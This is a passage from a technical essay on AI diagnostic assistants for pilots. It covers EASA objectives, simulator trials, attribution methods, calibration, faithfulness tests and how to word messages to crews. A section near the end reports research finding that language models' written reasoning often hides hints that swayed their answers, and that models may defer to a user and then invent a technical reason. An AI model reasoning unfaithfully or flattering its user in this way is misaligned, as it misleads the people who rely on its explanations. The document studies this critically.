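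The same Stanford laboratory has tested such an assistant in flight. Stanford University's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) describes 24 military test pilots flying a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant on a tablet and once without it. The researchers measured workload, decisions and the pilots' ability to diagnose obscure failures, and were still analysing the results in January 2026. Schlichting says the assistant can search the manuals and return guidance within seconds, which is an advantage over searching by hand if it finds the right page.

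A language model can give the wrong answer even when it has access to the right manual. *A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, compared two assistants in a simulator study with 23 pilots. One was a chatbot, Claude 3 Opus, that could retrieve information from the aircraft's manuals, airport information and instructional videos. The other, LISA, used rules and machine learning to compare live flight data with past accidents and near-accidents, and issued short, unprompted warnings.

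Both scenarios started at Telluride, a high mountain airport, on a very hot day with a fully loaded single-engined Beech G36. In the first, the engine produced too little power, and the only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. The correct response was to abandon the takeoff. Every pilot with the chatbot took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the second scenario, the engine worked, but the pilots had to choose the safer runway, set the flaps correctly and climb over the mountains. All the pilots with LISA succeeded, compared with 36% of those with the chatbot.

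Nine of the eleven pilots in the chatbot group did not use the chatbot in the second scenario. The other two used it and got advice to take off with the flaps partly extended. That helps most training aircraft, but the G36 needed its flaps up in those conditions. Arnold and colleagues say this advice contributed to two crashes. The error is the same kind as closing the Piper's cowl flap, but this time the correct handbook was available.

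The experiment is weaker evidence against language models than the crash figures suggest. At least five of the nine pilots who ignored the chatbot in the second scenario also failed, and no group flew without an assistant, so the chatbot's overall effect is unknown. LISA also warned pilots unprompted, whereas a pilot who hasn't noticed that the engine is weak has no reason to ask a chatbot about it. The scenarios were modelled on the kind of accident LISA had been built to recognise, and Claude 3 Opus is now an old model. A fairer test would compare LISA with a current language model that also monitors the flight and can warn pilots unprompted. According to Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* (2025), LISA's developers are turning it into a line of products called First Officer.

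### Letting the model choose only the words

In a safer design, a separate diagnostic engine, such as a model of the aircraft combined with a Bayesian network, finds the fault and its consequences and writes them to a structured record. The language model only puts this record into words and is not allowed to change it.

For the imaginary airliner, the record might give the left vane as the most likely fault (85%) and the left air data computer as the main alternative (12%), using the invented figures from earlier. It would also list the evidence, the instruments to use and the functions that still depend on the vane. An acceptable message would be: "Captain's airspeed and altitude unreliable. Left angle-of-attack vane is the likely cause. Use the first officer's instruments." An unacceptable one would be: "The left vane has failed. Ignore the stick shaker." The second message states a probability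 as a certainty and adds an instruction that isn't in the record. Following that instruction in a real stall could be fatal.

The design needs several checks around the language model:

- Before it writes anything, a program confirms that the record is complete and recent. A correct sentence about the aircraft's state two minutes ago could be dangerous.
- The display copies procedure steps word for word from the approved checklist, so the model never rewrites them.
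- A conventional program compares the draft with the record. It rejects any part, side, number or action that does not match, and any draft that omits a required warning or a serious alternative.
- If the draft fails or takes too long, the crew gets a sentence that engineers wrote in advance for that fault.

The comparison is the hardest of these to build because the same thing can be said in many ways. A program can easily check "left vane" but may not recognise "the sensor on your side". A second language model would handle varied wording better, but it might make the same mistakes as the first. Limiting the vocabulary is probably the better solution.

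With a limited vocabulary, though, prewritten sentences could handle most first messages without a language model. The model is more useful when the crew asks questions. If the captain asks whether a blocked airspeed probe could be responsible, the language model turns the question into a query, the engine compares the two faults, and the language model phrases the result. If the first officer reports ice on the probe, the language model passes that to the engine as new evidence, and the engine recalculates. This would be a reasonable way to meet HF-06's corollary about the pilot's arguments. But the model could misread a question, so the answer should make clear which question it addresses.

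FlightLLM only partly follows this design, because its language model can overrule the classifier. Under a related EASA principle, AI tools used by approved organisations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. This is not an approval route for flight-deck equipment, but it suggests why a strict check on the wording could make certification easier.

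The checks on wording cannot correct a wrong diagnosis or show that the reasons in the record are faithful.

### Spoken exchanges with the crew

EASA's 2024 concept paper leaves large language models to later editions, but it already sets objectives for AI systems that hold spoken conversations. Under HF-10, the system should process the user's requests, responses and reactions, and indicate that it has recognised the user's intention. EASA adds that the user should be able to spot a wrong interpretation easily. If the captain says "give me the right side", the reply "Showing first officer's air data on captain's display" would let the captain correct a mistake at once, while "OK" would not.

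Under HF-11, the system should also tell the user when he or she may have misunderstood it. EASA expects the system to detect this by monitoring both what the crew says in reply and what they do with the controls. Suppose the system reports that the captain's airspeed is unreliable, and the captain then selects that source for the autopilot. The system could get the captain's attention, repeat the message more briefly and ask whether the selection was intentional.

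The system should ask because the captain may have understood the diagnosis and disagreed with it. Misunderstanding and disagreement can look identical from the controls. A system that treated every disagreement as a misunderstanding would keep repeating its diagnosis instead of considering the captain's argument.

EASA treats misinterpretation separately, under HF-12. It occurs when the listener hears the words but wrongly infers what was left unsaid, and repeated requests or quick corrections may reveal it. Under HF-13, the system should resolve either kind of error once it has confirmed it, for instance by adding context or asking a question. But under HF-14, it should not interrupt other conversations except with something more urgent. During the vane failure, a long clarification could drown out a call from air traffic control.

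A fixed vocabulary and word order, like those pilots use on the radio, would reduce such errors and make the language model's output easier to check. But pilots would have to remember the permitted commands, possibly under stress. EASA also warns that a humanlike voice can make users too optimistic about what a system can do, so the system should tell them its limits (HF-15).

Noise and stress can make speech recognition unreliable just when the crew needs it. HF-21 therefore requires a way to switch off natural speech and use something else, such as a screen or keypad. The crew must still receive the information, so a mute button alone would not meet this requirement.

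## Choosing and checking explanation methods

A program can check that a message matches the system's record, but that doesn't show whether the reasons in the record are the real ones. Several methods can produce reasons, and the right one depends on the pilot's question. "What points to the left vane?" needs a different answer from "Why not the pitot probe?" or "How sure are you?" Under EXP-03, EASA lets a company choose its explanation methods but says it should identify and document them. EASA's examples apply mainly to neural networks that analyse images. The calculations below use the invented probabilities from the earlier vane example.

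### What points to the left vane?

The most direct way to explain a diagnosis is to use a model that people can read. Cantero, Galafate and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems*, count decision trees, sets of rules and linear regressions among such models. A decision tree works through a series of questions, and the path it takes is its explanation. For the vane, the path might be that the stick shaker is active on one side only, the two vanes' readings differ by more than 10 degrees, and the right vane's reading fits the pitch and climb angles, so the left vane is bad. Recording this path takes almost no extra computation, since the system has to go through the steps anyway. The explanation is also faithful, because those steps produced the diagnosis.

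A large model can be hard to read even when its procedure is simple. A person could work through a decision tree with six questions by hand, but not one with thousands of branches. A trace also accurately shows only how the model reached its diagnosis, and the model may not match the aircraft. If the designers left the static port out of the model, the trace will omit it too.

An opaque model, such as a neural network, leaves no such trace. Engineers can apply an attribution method to it, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output. Many of these methods use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. For input *i* out of *n* inputs, the Shapley value is:

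φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in that set. In the usual version, v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are fixed at their actual values. The second bracket is the change in v when input *i* is added to S. The first bracket weights each set so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally.

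For the vane, v(S) is the probability of a vane fault given only some of the symptoms.

| Symptoms included | Probability of a vane fault |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Stick shaker | 77.1% |
| Airspeeds disagree | 34.3% |
| Altitudes disagree | 52.5% |
| Stick shaker and airspeeds | 79.9% |
| Stick shaker and altitudes | 83.8% |
| Airspeeds and altitudes | 51.8% |
| All three | 85.0% |

The stick shaker adds 47.1 points on its own, 45.6 after the airspeed disagreement, 31.3 after the altitude disagreement and 33.2 after both. Its Shapley value is the average of these four figures, weighted 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which is 39.6 points. The altitude disagreement gets 13.2 points and the airspeed disagreement 2.1. Apart from rounding, the three values add up to the rise from 30% to 85%.

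The number of combinations grows from eight for three symptoms to more than a quadrillion for 50 signals. Exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026), so no known method is fast in every case. The popular tool SHAP usually estimates them from a sample of combinations. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports average SHAP run times from under a tenth of a second to 28 seconds on tables of data. On images of handwritten digits the average was 281 seconds, which is longer than a pilot with an active stick shaker could wait.

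Gradient methods, one of three families that *LiteInception* (2026) lists, are faster. They measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly, and the simplest need only about one extra pass through the network. Grouping the inputs also saves time because there are fewer combinations to consider. *TGTV* (2026) describes a fault-finding method for drones that gives Shapley values to six segments of a flight, which have only 64 combinations, then lists the five sensors that mattered most in the critical periods. However, a group's score can leave unclear which signal inside the group mattered.

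### When a symptom gets the credit

Attribution methods score a model's inputs, but the fault a pilot wants to know about may not be one of them. If a classifier receives only the three alerts, the stick shaker will rank highest and the vane will not appear in the explanation. An engineer who assumed the highest-ranked input was the cause would start by checking the stall-warning computer.

Giving the classifier the vane's angle doesn't fully solve this. A high score for the left vane's reading shows that the classifier used the reading, but not whether it treated the reading as true or false. The score could be just as high if the classifier had accepted the reading as true and diagnosed a stall. To identify the cause from the high-scoring inputs, the system also needs a map of how faults produce symptoms.

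*An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) describes one way to add such a map. Its method, XS2C, uses a neural network to learn how sensors normally influence one another. When some of those influences break down, it applies the logic of model-based diagnosis to find the component they have in common. The design is promising for industrial plants, but the paper leaves the problem of faulty sensors to future work, so the current version would be poorly suited to diagnosing a bad vane.

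Shapley values can also mislead about which input mattered. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two on/off inputs, A and B. When A is on, the output is 1 whatever B is. When A is off, the output is 1.5 with B on and −0.5 with B off. When both are on, A alone determines the output of 1, but the Shapley values give all the credit to B. A's value is zero because learning that A is on raises the average output by 0.25 when B is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 when B is known to be on.

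SHAP would still give the wrong answer to a pilot who asks what decided the diagnosis, even if it correctly measures how each input moves the average output. Létoffé and colleagues proposed a different score, based on which sets of inputs guarantee the result, and compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement ranged from 0.0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small set of flower measurements. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the flower data but fair for several of the harder datasets.

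The scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the fault. SHAP fills in the missing inputs from a set of background examples, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that different background sets can produce different explanations of the same output. Background examples from cruise flight, for instance, could make an ordinary climb look significant. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that the way engineers encode each input can also change the explanation.

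### Why the vane and not something else?

A contrastive explanation compares two possible faults. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) bases such explanations on the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely a symptom is with one fault than with the other. A positive weight favours the first fault and a negative weight favours the second. With natural logarithms, a weight of +0.69 doubles the odds of the first fault. The weights of the symptoms are added to the logarithm of the prior odds, which are the odds before any symptoms appear.

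The stick shaker is 18 times as likely to activate with a bad vane as with a bad pitot probe, so its entry is the logarithm of 18, +2.89. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| | Vane over pitot probe | Vane over air data computer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | −0.29 | +1.10 |
| Stick shaker | +2.89 | +0.59 |
| Airspeeds disagree | −0.17 | +0.13 |
| Altitudes disagree | +0.85 | +0.15 |
| Total | +3.28 | +1.97 |
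| Odds | About 27 to 1 | About 7 to 1 |

The stick shaker is again the decisive evidence against the pitot probe, while the airspeed disagreement is slight evidence against the vane. The Shapley values obscured the second point because they gave the airspeed disagreement 2.1 points in favour of the vane for being strong evidence against a real stall.

The symptoms are weaker evidence for a vane fault over an air data computer fault than the overall odds suggest. More than half of the total log-odds, 1.10 out of 1.97, comes from the assumption that vanes fail three times as often as computers. The symptoms alone favour a vane fault by only 2.4 to 1. If a bad batch had made computer faults three times as common as vane faults, the overall odds would slightly favour a computer fault. The explanation should tell the pilot that the system ranks the vane first mainly because vanes fail more often,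 which may not be true of this particular aircraft.

The system could also look for better evidence. With the likelihoods used earlier, a large difference between the two vanes adds 2.94 to the case against the computer. This raises the odds to about 137 to 1, and the measurements now contribute much more than the prior.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue that explanations should rule out every alternative, in small steps, using only the most relevant facts. On the imaginary airliner, the system could first explain why it suspects a fault on the left side rather than a real stall, and then why it suspects the vane. Most of the ten machine-learning practitioners who tried a tool built on these principles used it successfully, but some struggled with prior probabilities. Their difficulty is a reason to give pilots the prior in words, though none of the ten was diagnosing a fault in flight.

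This method takes very little computation with a Bayesian network, which already contains the likelihoods. An opaque classifier needs a separate way to estimate them, and errors in those estimates become errors in the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid counting overlapping symptoms twice by calculating each symptom's weight given the evidence already counted, but the weight then depends on the order of counting.

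A language model can also write a contrastive explanation, but there is less assurance that the explanation is faithful. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) describes a system in which a DeepSeek model receives the faults that a neural network ranks as most likely, the unusual readings, and an engineering database of how each fault develops. The DeepSeek model then writes a report that includes reasons for excluding the other candidates. Those reasons may be technically sound, but the neural network did not necessarily use them.

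### What would change the diagnosis?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would produce a different output. For example, if the airspeed and altitude disagreements had appeared without the stick shaker, the most likely fault would be a bad pitot probe, at 74%. Removing either disagreement, or both, would leave the vane as the most likely fault.

The stick shaker is therefore the smallest set of symptoms that can change the answer. It is also the smallest set that guarantees the answer, because the vane comes first whenever the stick shaker is active. Létoffé and colleagues use logic to find both kinds of set, and each kind can be computed from the other. Every smallest set that guarantees the answer shares at least one member with every smallest set that can change it, much as Reiter's diagnoses share members with every conflict.

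A counterfactual is more useful to a crew when it concerns something they can check. If the two vanes agreed, the air data computer would become the most likely fault, at 60%, and the probability of a vane fault would fall to 23%. This gives the crew a reason to look at the vane readings. A counterfactual that begins "if the stick shaker had stayed silent" is less useful because it describes something that can no longer happen.

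The simplest search for a counterfactual changes one input at a time, so 50 on/off inputs need 50 extra runs of the model. Searching combinations of inputs or continuous readings takes much longer. A careless search can also produce impossible cases, such as an aircraft whose altitude changes by 5,000 feet in a second. Some small changes alter the output for no sensible reason. Létoffé and colleagues point out that counterfactuals are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model changes its answer. If a half-degree change in pitch switched the diagnosis from a vane fault to a pitot fault, the counterfactual would be faithful to the model, but it would mainly show that the model was fragile.

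### Has anything like this happened before?

A system can answer this by retrieving similar recordings. *A Heterogeneous Long-Micro Scale Cascading Architecture for General Aviation Health Management* (2026) describes a method for light aircraft that finds the healthy flights most similar to a faulty one and plots them together. In one case, the oil temperature stayed abnormally steady during a go-around (an abandoned landing), although flight conditions were changing. An engineer can see this in the plot without understanding the neural network.

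Retrieval is usually fast if the system has indexed the recordings in advance, but rare faults have few precedents. The closest recording of a bad vane might come from a different aircraft type or phase of flight. A retrieved case is a faithful explanation only if it helped determine the diagnosis, as it does in a model that classifies each flight by its nearest neighbours. If the system looks up a case after a separate model has made the diagnosis, the case only illustrates that diagnosis. It could still help the engineer who meets the aircraft, but a crew in a climb would rarely have time to compare plots.

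### How sure is the system?

EASA wants the system to indicate its level of confidence, based on measurements or an uncertainty calculation (EXP-04). The system should also monitor whether its confidence stays within specified limits and include this information in explanations as needed (EXP-07).

A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 85% of the diagnoses the system makes with 85% confidence are right. To check this, engineers can group test cases by confidence. If 200 test diagnoses have a confidence of about 85%, about 170 should be right. If only 130 are, the system is overconfident, and engineers can correct its figures to show 65% in such cases. Applying the correction in flight takes almost no time.

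Calibration is much harder to show for confidence levels near 100%. If 300 diagnoses with 99% confidence all turn out to be right, engineers can be 95% sure only that the error rate is below about 1%. Calibration can also hold on average but fail where it matters, because underconfidence about common faults can cancel out overconfidence about rare ones.

The mix of test cases also affects the odds. If engineers simulated vane and computer faults equally often, the odds in favour of a vane fault would be 2.4 to 1 in their tests, compared with 7 to 1 in service, so it is worth calibrating the evidence separately from the prior. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) sets out when a calculated ratio properly represents evidence. Roughly speaking, a weight of +2.89 in favour of the vane over the probe should occur 18 times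 as often with faulty vanes as with faulty probes.

### What has the system not considered?

A system that was well calibrated in testing can still meet a situation its tests didn't cover. Under EXP-05, it should monitor whether its inputs stay within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. EASA wants this check to cover both the range of each input and the distribution of the inputs. For example, a high pitch angle and a low thrust setting may each be within range even if the system has never received them together during a climb. Range checks are very fast, and checks for unusual combinations take somewhat longer.

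The system should also check how well its best candidate fits the symptoms. With the invented likelihoods, a bad vane would produce all three symptoms about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50), so it fits them well. If even the best candidate would produce the observed symptoms only once in a thousand cases, a fault is probably missing from the list, and the system could report that no known fault explains the readings. The language model in *TGTV*'s drone system has a related option, which is to abstain instead of answering "fault" or "normal".

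Neither check would reveal that the system had left out a fault that looks like a known one, such as the blocked static port missing from the vane example. A short list of the faults the system compared would at least let a pilot notice the omission.

### Readable models from the start, or explanations afterwards?

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues note that some researchers argue high-stakes applications should always use readable models, although opaque models are very common in practice. The argument is especially strong when a pilot has seconds to act, because a readable model's explanation is faithful by design and takes almost no extra time to produce. An explanation added afterwards can be slow, and someone has to show that it matches what the model did.

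The argument for opaque models is that they may detect more, such as a failing engine before any alert appears. Requiring a readable model could delay the diagnosis or make it less accurate. Cantero and colleagues therefore tell developers to weigh accuracy against readability.

Accurate models are not always opaque. ProADAPT, the most accurate detector in NASA's tests on the full ADAPT system, was a Bayesian network, which is fairly readable. This does not settle how current models would compare, but it means a company should have to show that an opaque model performs better on faults in its own systems.

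Some explanation methods fit a simple model to an opaque model's behaviour around a single case. LIME is the best known. The simple model is readable, but it may match the original poorly, especially where the diagnosis changes abruptly. The pilot would then get a clear but inaccurate explanation of how the original model reached its diagnosis.

A better compromise is to use the opaque model as a detector and treat its output as one more symptom. Suppose tests show that it flags 90% of vane faults and 2% of pitot faults. A flag then adds 3.81 to the log-odds of a vane fault over a pitot fault. The Bayesian network can use this figure and show it to the crew without anyone explaining the detector's internal calculations. Pilots already rely on instruments this way, knowing how reliable they are without following their electronics. The detector's error rates still have to hold in service, and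 its flags may repeat evidence already counted from other symptoms.

A readable model is the better choice for diagnosing a fault from its symptoms, unless an opaque model finds dangerous faults that the readable one misses. In that case, detecting those faults matters more than having a clearer explanation.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The most direct test of an explanation is to remove the evidence it cites and run the model again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when the top inputs are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top inputs remain. In the vane example, removing the stick shaker lowers the probability of a vane fault from 85% to 52%, and keeping only the stick shaker lowers it to 77%. Both results support the claim that the stick shaker mattered most.

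Another measure checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output. Shapley values always do by definition, so passing this check isn't evidence that an individual score is right.

Removing an input usually means giving the model another value in its place. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on this replacement. Treating the stick shaker as unknown leaves the probability of a bad vane at 52%, but treating it as silent lowers that probability to 11%, because silence is evidence against a bad vane. Zero would be a poor replacement for a vane angle because it is a real reading with its own meaning. Engineers should use values that could occur in flight and check whether their conclusions hold with a different replacement.

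Injecting known faults is also useful, but it mainly tests the diagnosis, and a system can name the right fault for the wrong reason. For example, if every recording of a bad vane came from the same aircraft, a classifier might learn to recognise that aircraft by a small quirk in its engine data. To test the explanation method, engineers can plant such a shortcut, confirm that the classifier uses it, and check whether the explanation reveals it. If the explanation attributes the diagnosis to the vane readings instead, it is false, even though it sounds plausible.

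*XAI-Units* (2025) applies a similar idea using unit tests, which are small checks with known answers. It was developed partly because attribution methods often disagree about the same output. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared methods on artificial data and found that none was best in every setting. It recommends choosing a method by its measured accuracy rather than its reputation.

Engineers should also check that small changes, such as ordinary sensor noise, don't rearrange the reasons an explanation gives. In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) address the related problem that some methods give different answers when run repeatedly on the same case. They count how often a method selects the same inputs and compare this with a starting assumption that each input is as likely to be relevant as not. For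 two selected inputs, the prior probability is one in four. The weight of evidence is +3.30 if 90 of 100 runs select the same two, and +1.10 if only 50 do.

A stable explanation can still be wrong. Conti and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their stability score grows without limit as the variation between runs disappears, even if the method picks the same irrelevant inputs every time. They can also compare the selected inputs with expert knowledge, but agreement with experts doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model. If the model relies on irrelevant inputs, a faithful explanation should differ from what experts expect.

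Some instability in explanations is also legitimate. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) warns that common measures can unfairly penalise changes in attributions. At the point where the stick shaker starts, for example, a tiny increase in the measured angle of attack changes the evidence, so the explanation should change too.

### What recent tests have found

Recent results for attribution methods are mixed at best. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. In the test with a linear classifier, the correlation was 0.256 for how much a feature mattered and −0.054, indistinguishable from zero, for whether it pushed the output up or down. The classifier's own weights, a simpler measure, did better on direction, at 0.410.

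Features inside a language model are very different from flight data, so these numbers do not predict how SHAP would perform on an airliner. But direction matters a great deal in diagnosis. If an explanation correctly listed the airspeed disagreement as relevant but reversed whether it pointed to the vane or the pitot probe, the crew could diagnose the wrong fault.

Language models can also explain their answers by writing out their reasoning, but that reasoning may not mention what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this in 12 models with downloadable weights by adding hints, such as a user's suggested answer, to 498 multiple-choice questions. Over 41,832 runs, the share of hint-changed answers for which the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Earlier tests had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for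 DeepSeek-R1.

How often the models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, and hints that invited them to agree with the user 53.9% of the time. The second figure matters for a system that exchanges arguments with a pilot, because the system might give in to the captain and then offer a technical reason for the change.

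Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. A crew would normally see only the answer, so the lower figure is closer to what a pilot would experience.

These percentages depend partly on how the cases are scored. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Not every omission makes an explanation false, since it may leave out one influence and still describe others correctly. But if an explanation for a pilot leaves out the decisive influence, that is a serious flaw even if everything else is accurate.

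A stricter test changes the reasoning. As Young recounts, earlier researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model still diagnoses a faulty vane after its reasoning is edited to state that both vanes agree, the reasoning probably did not determine the answer. Other researchers had a model translate each question into a program, then ran the program to get the answer, so the steps from program to answer are faithful by design. Using a diagnostic engine to find the fault and a language model only to phrase the result has much the same benefit.

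### Showing validity under EXP-17

EASA does not define validity in EXP-17, so a company could define a valid explanation as one that states true facts about the aircraft, gives the reasons that determined the system's output, and reports calibrated confidence. The company could then test the facts, reasons and confidence levels separately.

| Statement to the pilot | Test | Sign of an invalid explanation |
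|---|---|---|
| "The stick shaker counted most" | Withhold each symptom in turn and rerun the diagnosis | Another symptom causes a larger drop |
| "The right vane fits normal flight" | Compare it with the pitch and climb angles, then alter it and rerun | The reading doesn't fit, or altering it changes nothing |
| "A pitot fault rarely sets off the stick shaker" | Simulate many pitot faults | The stick shaker often activates |
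| "If the vanes agreed, the computer would be likelier" | Rerun with matching vane readings | The computer does not become likelier |
| "85% likely" | Count how often similar diagnoses were right | The success rate is clearly different |

EXP-17 applies to every output that matters to the pilot's task, so a good average result would not be enough. An explanation method might work well for engine faults, which are common in the test data, and badly for vane faults. The company should report results for each fault, with the dangerous ones first, and set the pass marks before running the tests.

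Testing should also cover the final wording. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a model's explainability, the explanation made from it, and the interface that presents the explanation. A display can mislead even when the recorded reasons are faithful. For example, a message that listed only the three symptoms would be accurate, but it would hide that most of the case against the air data computer came from the prior.

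Testing can continue once the system is in service. Under EXP-09, the company should provide a way to record the data needed after a flight to explain the system's behaviour. If the recording includes the inputs, the diagnosis and the reasons shown to the crew, engineers can replay a real fault with the cited evidence removed. They would need the exact version of the model that was on the aircraft and, if the explanation method uses random samples, the same samples.

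## Deciding what to tell the crew, when and in what form

Even a faithful explanation doesn't help a crew that has no time to take it in. EASA's guidance seems to contradict itself on whether to explain a fault when the situation is both complex and time-critical, as when a vane fails just after takeoff. In HF-06, EASA asks for a shared diagnosis in complex abnormal situations, but in its text on timing, it sees "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation when the situation is time-critical.

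EASA's timing text makes most sense as a warning against long explanations. The literal reading has some merit, because in the first seconds of a failure pilots fall back on practised responses such as memory items, and a reason they have to think about could slow them down. But EASA's text on level of detail (EXP-13) calls for concise explanations when time is short, rather than none. Under HF-07, the system should also notice when a hurried pilot is making a poor decision, suggest a better one in a form that suits the time available, and leave the pilot long enough to act on it. Few pilots would change their minds at such a moment without being given some reason.

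### Giving each fact a deadline

Much of the conflict goes away if the system sorts information by how soon the crew needs it. The action comes first and the cause next, with more detail on request and a full record after the flight. Electronic checklists already do some of this. The one Boorman (2001) describes puts the right checklist in a queue as soon as a fault message appears, and moves steps for later in the flight to the approach or landing checklist. It also collects notes about new limits, which the crew must review to complete the approach checklist. The crew can then deal with the failure without having to memorise everything that will matter an hour later.

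Designers could give each fact in a diagnosis a deadline, the last moment at which it could still change what the crew does. On the imaginary airliner, the crew needs to know within seconds which instruments to trust. A limit on cruising altitude can wait until they plan the cruise, and the state of the vane's wiring can wait until an engineer meets the aircraft.

Some warnings need to appear before a particular event rather than within a fixed time. On Lion Air 610, the false reading began to activate MCAS once the flaps were up. A warning about automatic trim should therefore appear before the crew raises the flaps. If a pilot reaches for the flap lever early, the system should show the warning immediately.

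The first prompt should not wait for a complete diagnosis. If the system needs another ten seconds to work out which side has failed, it should immediately prompt the crew to carry out the memory items, which work whichever instrument is wrong, and name the failed side later.

A busy pilot may never ask for detail that is available only on request. Arnold and colleagues found that an assistant improved safety when it alerted pilots sparingly but without being asked. The system should present all the information the crew needs for safety without waiting for them to ask.

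### The vane message at three levels of detail

At about 150 words a minute, a person can say 12 words in five seconds and 75 in thirty. The messages should be shorter than that because the crew also has to fly and talk to each other. All the readings in this example are invented.

| Time available | Form | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Five seconds | Spoken once and displayed | Airspeed unreliable, captain's side. Memory items. Use first officer's instruments. |
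| Thirty seconds | Displayed | Left angle-of-attack vane probably reads too high. With flaps up, automatic trim may push nose down: trim checklist ready. Right vane, pitch and climb angle show no stall, so stick shaker probably false. |
| On request: evidence | Displayed | Left vane 28°, right vane 7°. Pitch minus climb angle also gives 7°. |
| On request: other faults | Displayed | Left air data computer: would rarely make the vanes disagree. Left pitot probe: would rarely set off the stick shaker. Blocked static port: not assessed. |
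| On request: still using the left vane | Displayed | Captain's stick shaker, airspeed and altitude. Automatic trim. |
| On request: later in the flight | Displayed | Stick shaker may continue on approach. Cruise may have to stay below 29,000 feet, using more fuel. |

The first message opens with "airspeed unreliable" because that is the name of both the problem and its checklist. The memory items are a safe response whichever part on the left side has failed. The message states which side has the bad instruments and which has the good ones, because crews can get this wrong. *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues) describes a corporate jet in 1991 whose captain's airspeed had read oddly on the previous flight. On the next flight, the first officer's airspeed climbed and an overspeed warning sounded. The crew reduced power,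 saw the captain's airspeed fall, and assumed that the captain's instrument was at fault again. It was the first officer's air data computer that had failed, and the aircraft stalled before the crew recovered.

The first message leaves out the captain's altitude because a crew that switches to the first officer's instruments will stop using it. It also leaves out the vane because the first response would be the same for a faulty vane, pitot probe or air data computer. The message still partly meets HF-06, since "airspeed unreliable, captain's side" is a coarse diagnosis.

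Leaving out the stick shaker is the riskiest of these choices, because it is the symptom the captain is most aware of. But a five-second message has no room for the evidence a pilot would need before disregarding a stall warning. The system should send this message only if the right vane and the flight path both provide evidence against a stall. Otherwise, the crew's first task is to recover from the stall.

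The cause is worth including in the second message because a bad vane, unlike a bad pitot probe, also affects the trim. The trim warning comes next because the crew must act on it soonest. The message also includes the stick shaker and the evidence about it, and the first officer can check the pitch and climb against the instruments on their own side.

The second message doesn't mention the air data computer. Under the invented figures used earlier, the probability of a computer fault is below 1% once the system accounts for the difference between the vanes, and the crew would use the same instruments and need no further precautions. A real stall is far less likely, but the message covers it because the crew would have to respond so differently. The message also gives no percentage for a vane fault, because the crew would do the same things at 95% as at 99%, and a figure that close to certainty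 is hard to justify.

The detail available on request is arranged by question so that a pilot can go straight to one part. It includes the fact that the system did not assess the static port, because a pilot who suspects a blockage there needs to know that the system has not ruled it out. The items for later in the flight have their own deadlines, so the system should bring them up again when the crew sets a cruising altitude or starts to prepare the approach.

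The full record is for people on the ground. EASA wants it to contain enough to reconstruct the sequence of the system's inputs and outputs, and to show when communication with the user broke down. That may require recordings of what the pilots said or images of what they did. For the vane, the record should include when each message appeared and which details the crew opened, as well as the readings an engineer would need. EASA expects an aircraft to store the record in a memory unit that can survive a crash.

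### What to explain before the flight

Pilots can get some of the explanation before takeoff, through training that gives them "latent explainability". EASA also suggests telling them about any settings their airline has changed.

Training could sensibly cover what is the same on every flight, leaving the message to cover what is particular to this one. Pilots of the imaginary airliner could learn that each vane affects the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude readings on its side, and that the automatic trim also uses a vane. They could practise the failure in a simulator with the same messages used in flight. They would then recall most of the consequences when they read "left vane". They would also learn what "probably" means in a message, and which faults the system does not assess.

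Training is also the best time to explain the system's vocabulary. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues showed six airline pilots a mock-up of a rerouting assistant from HAIKU, an EU project on teamwork between people and AI in aviation. The pilots could rank three priorities: passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort". They understood the first two but had trouble judging the third, and the researchers concluded that pilots would need training in what each priority meant.

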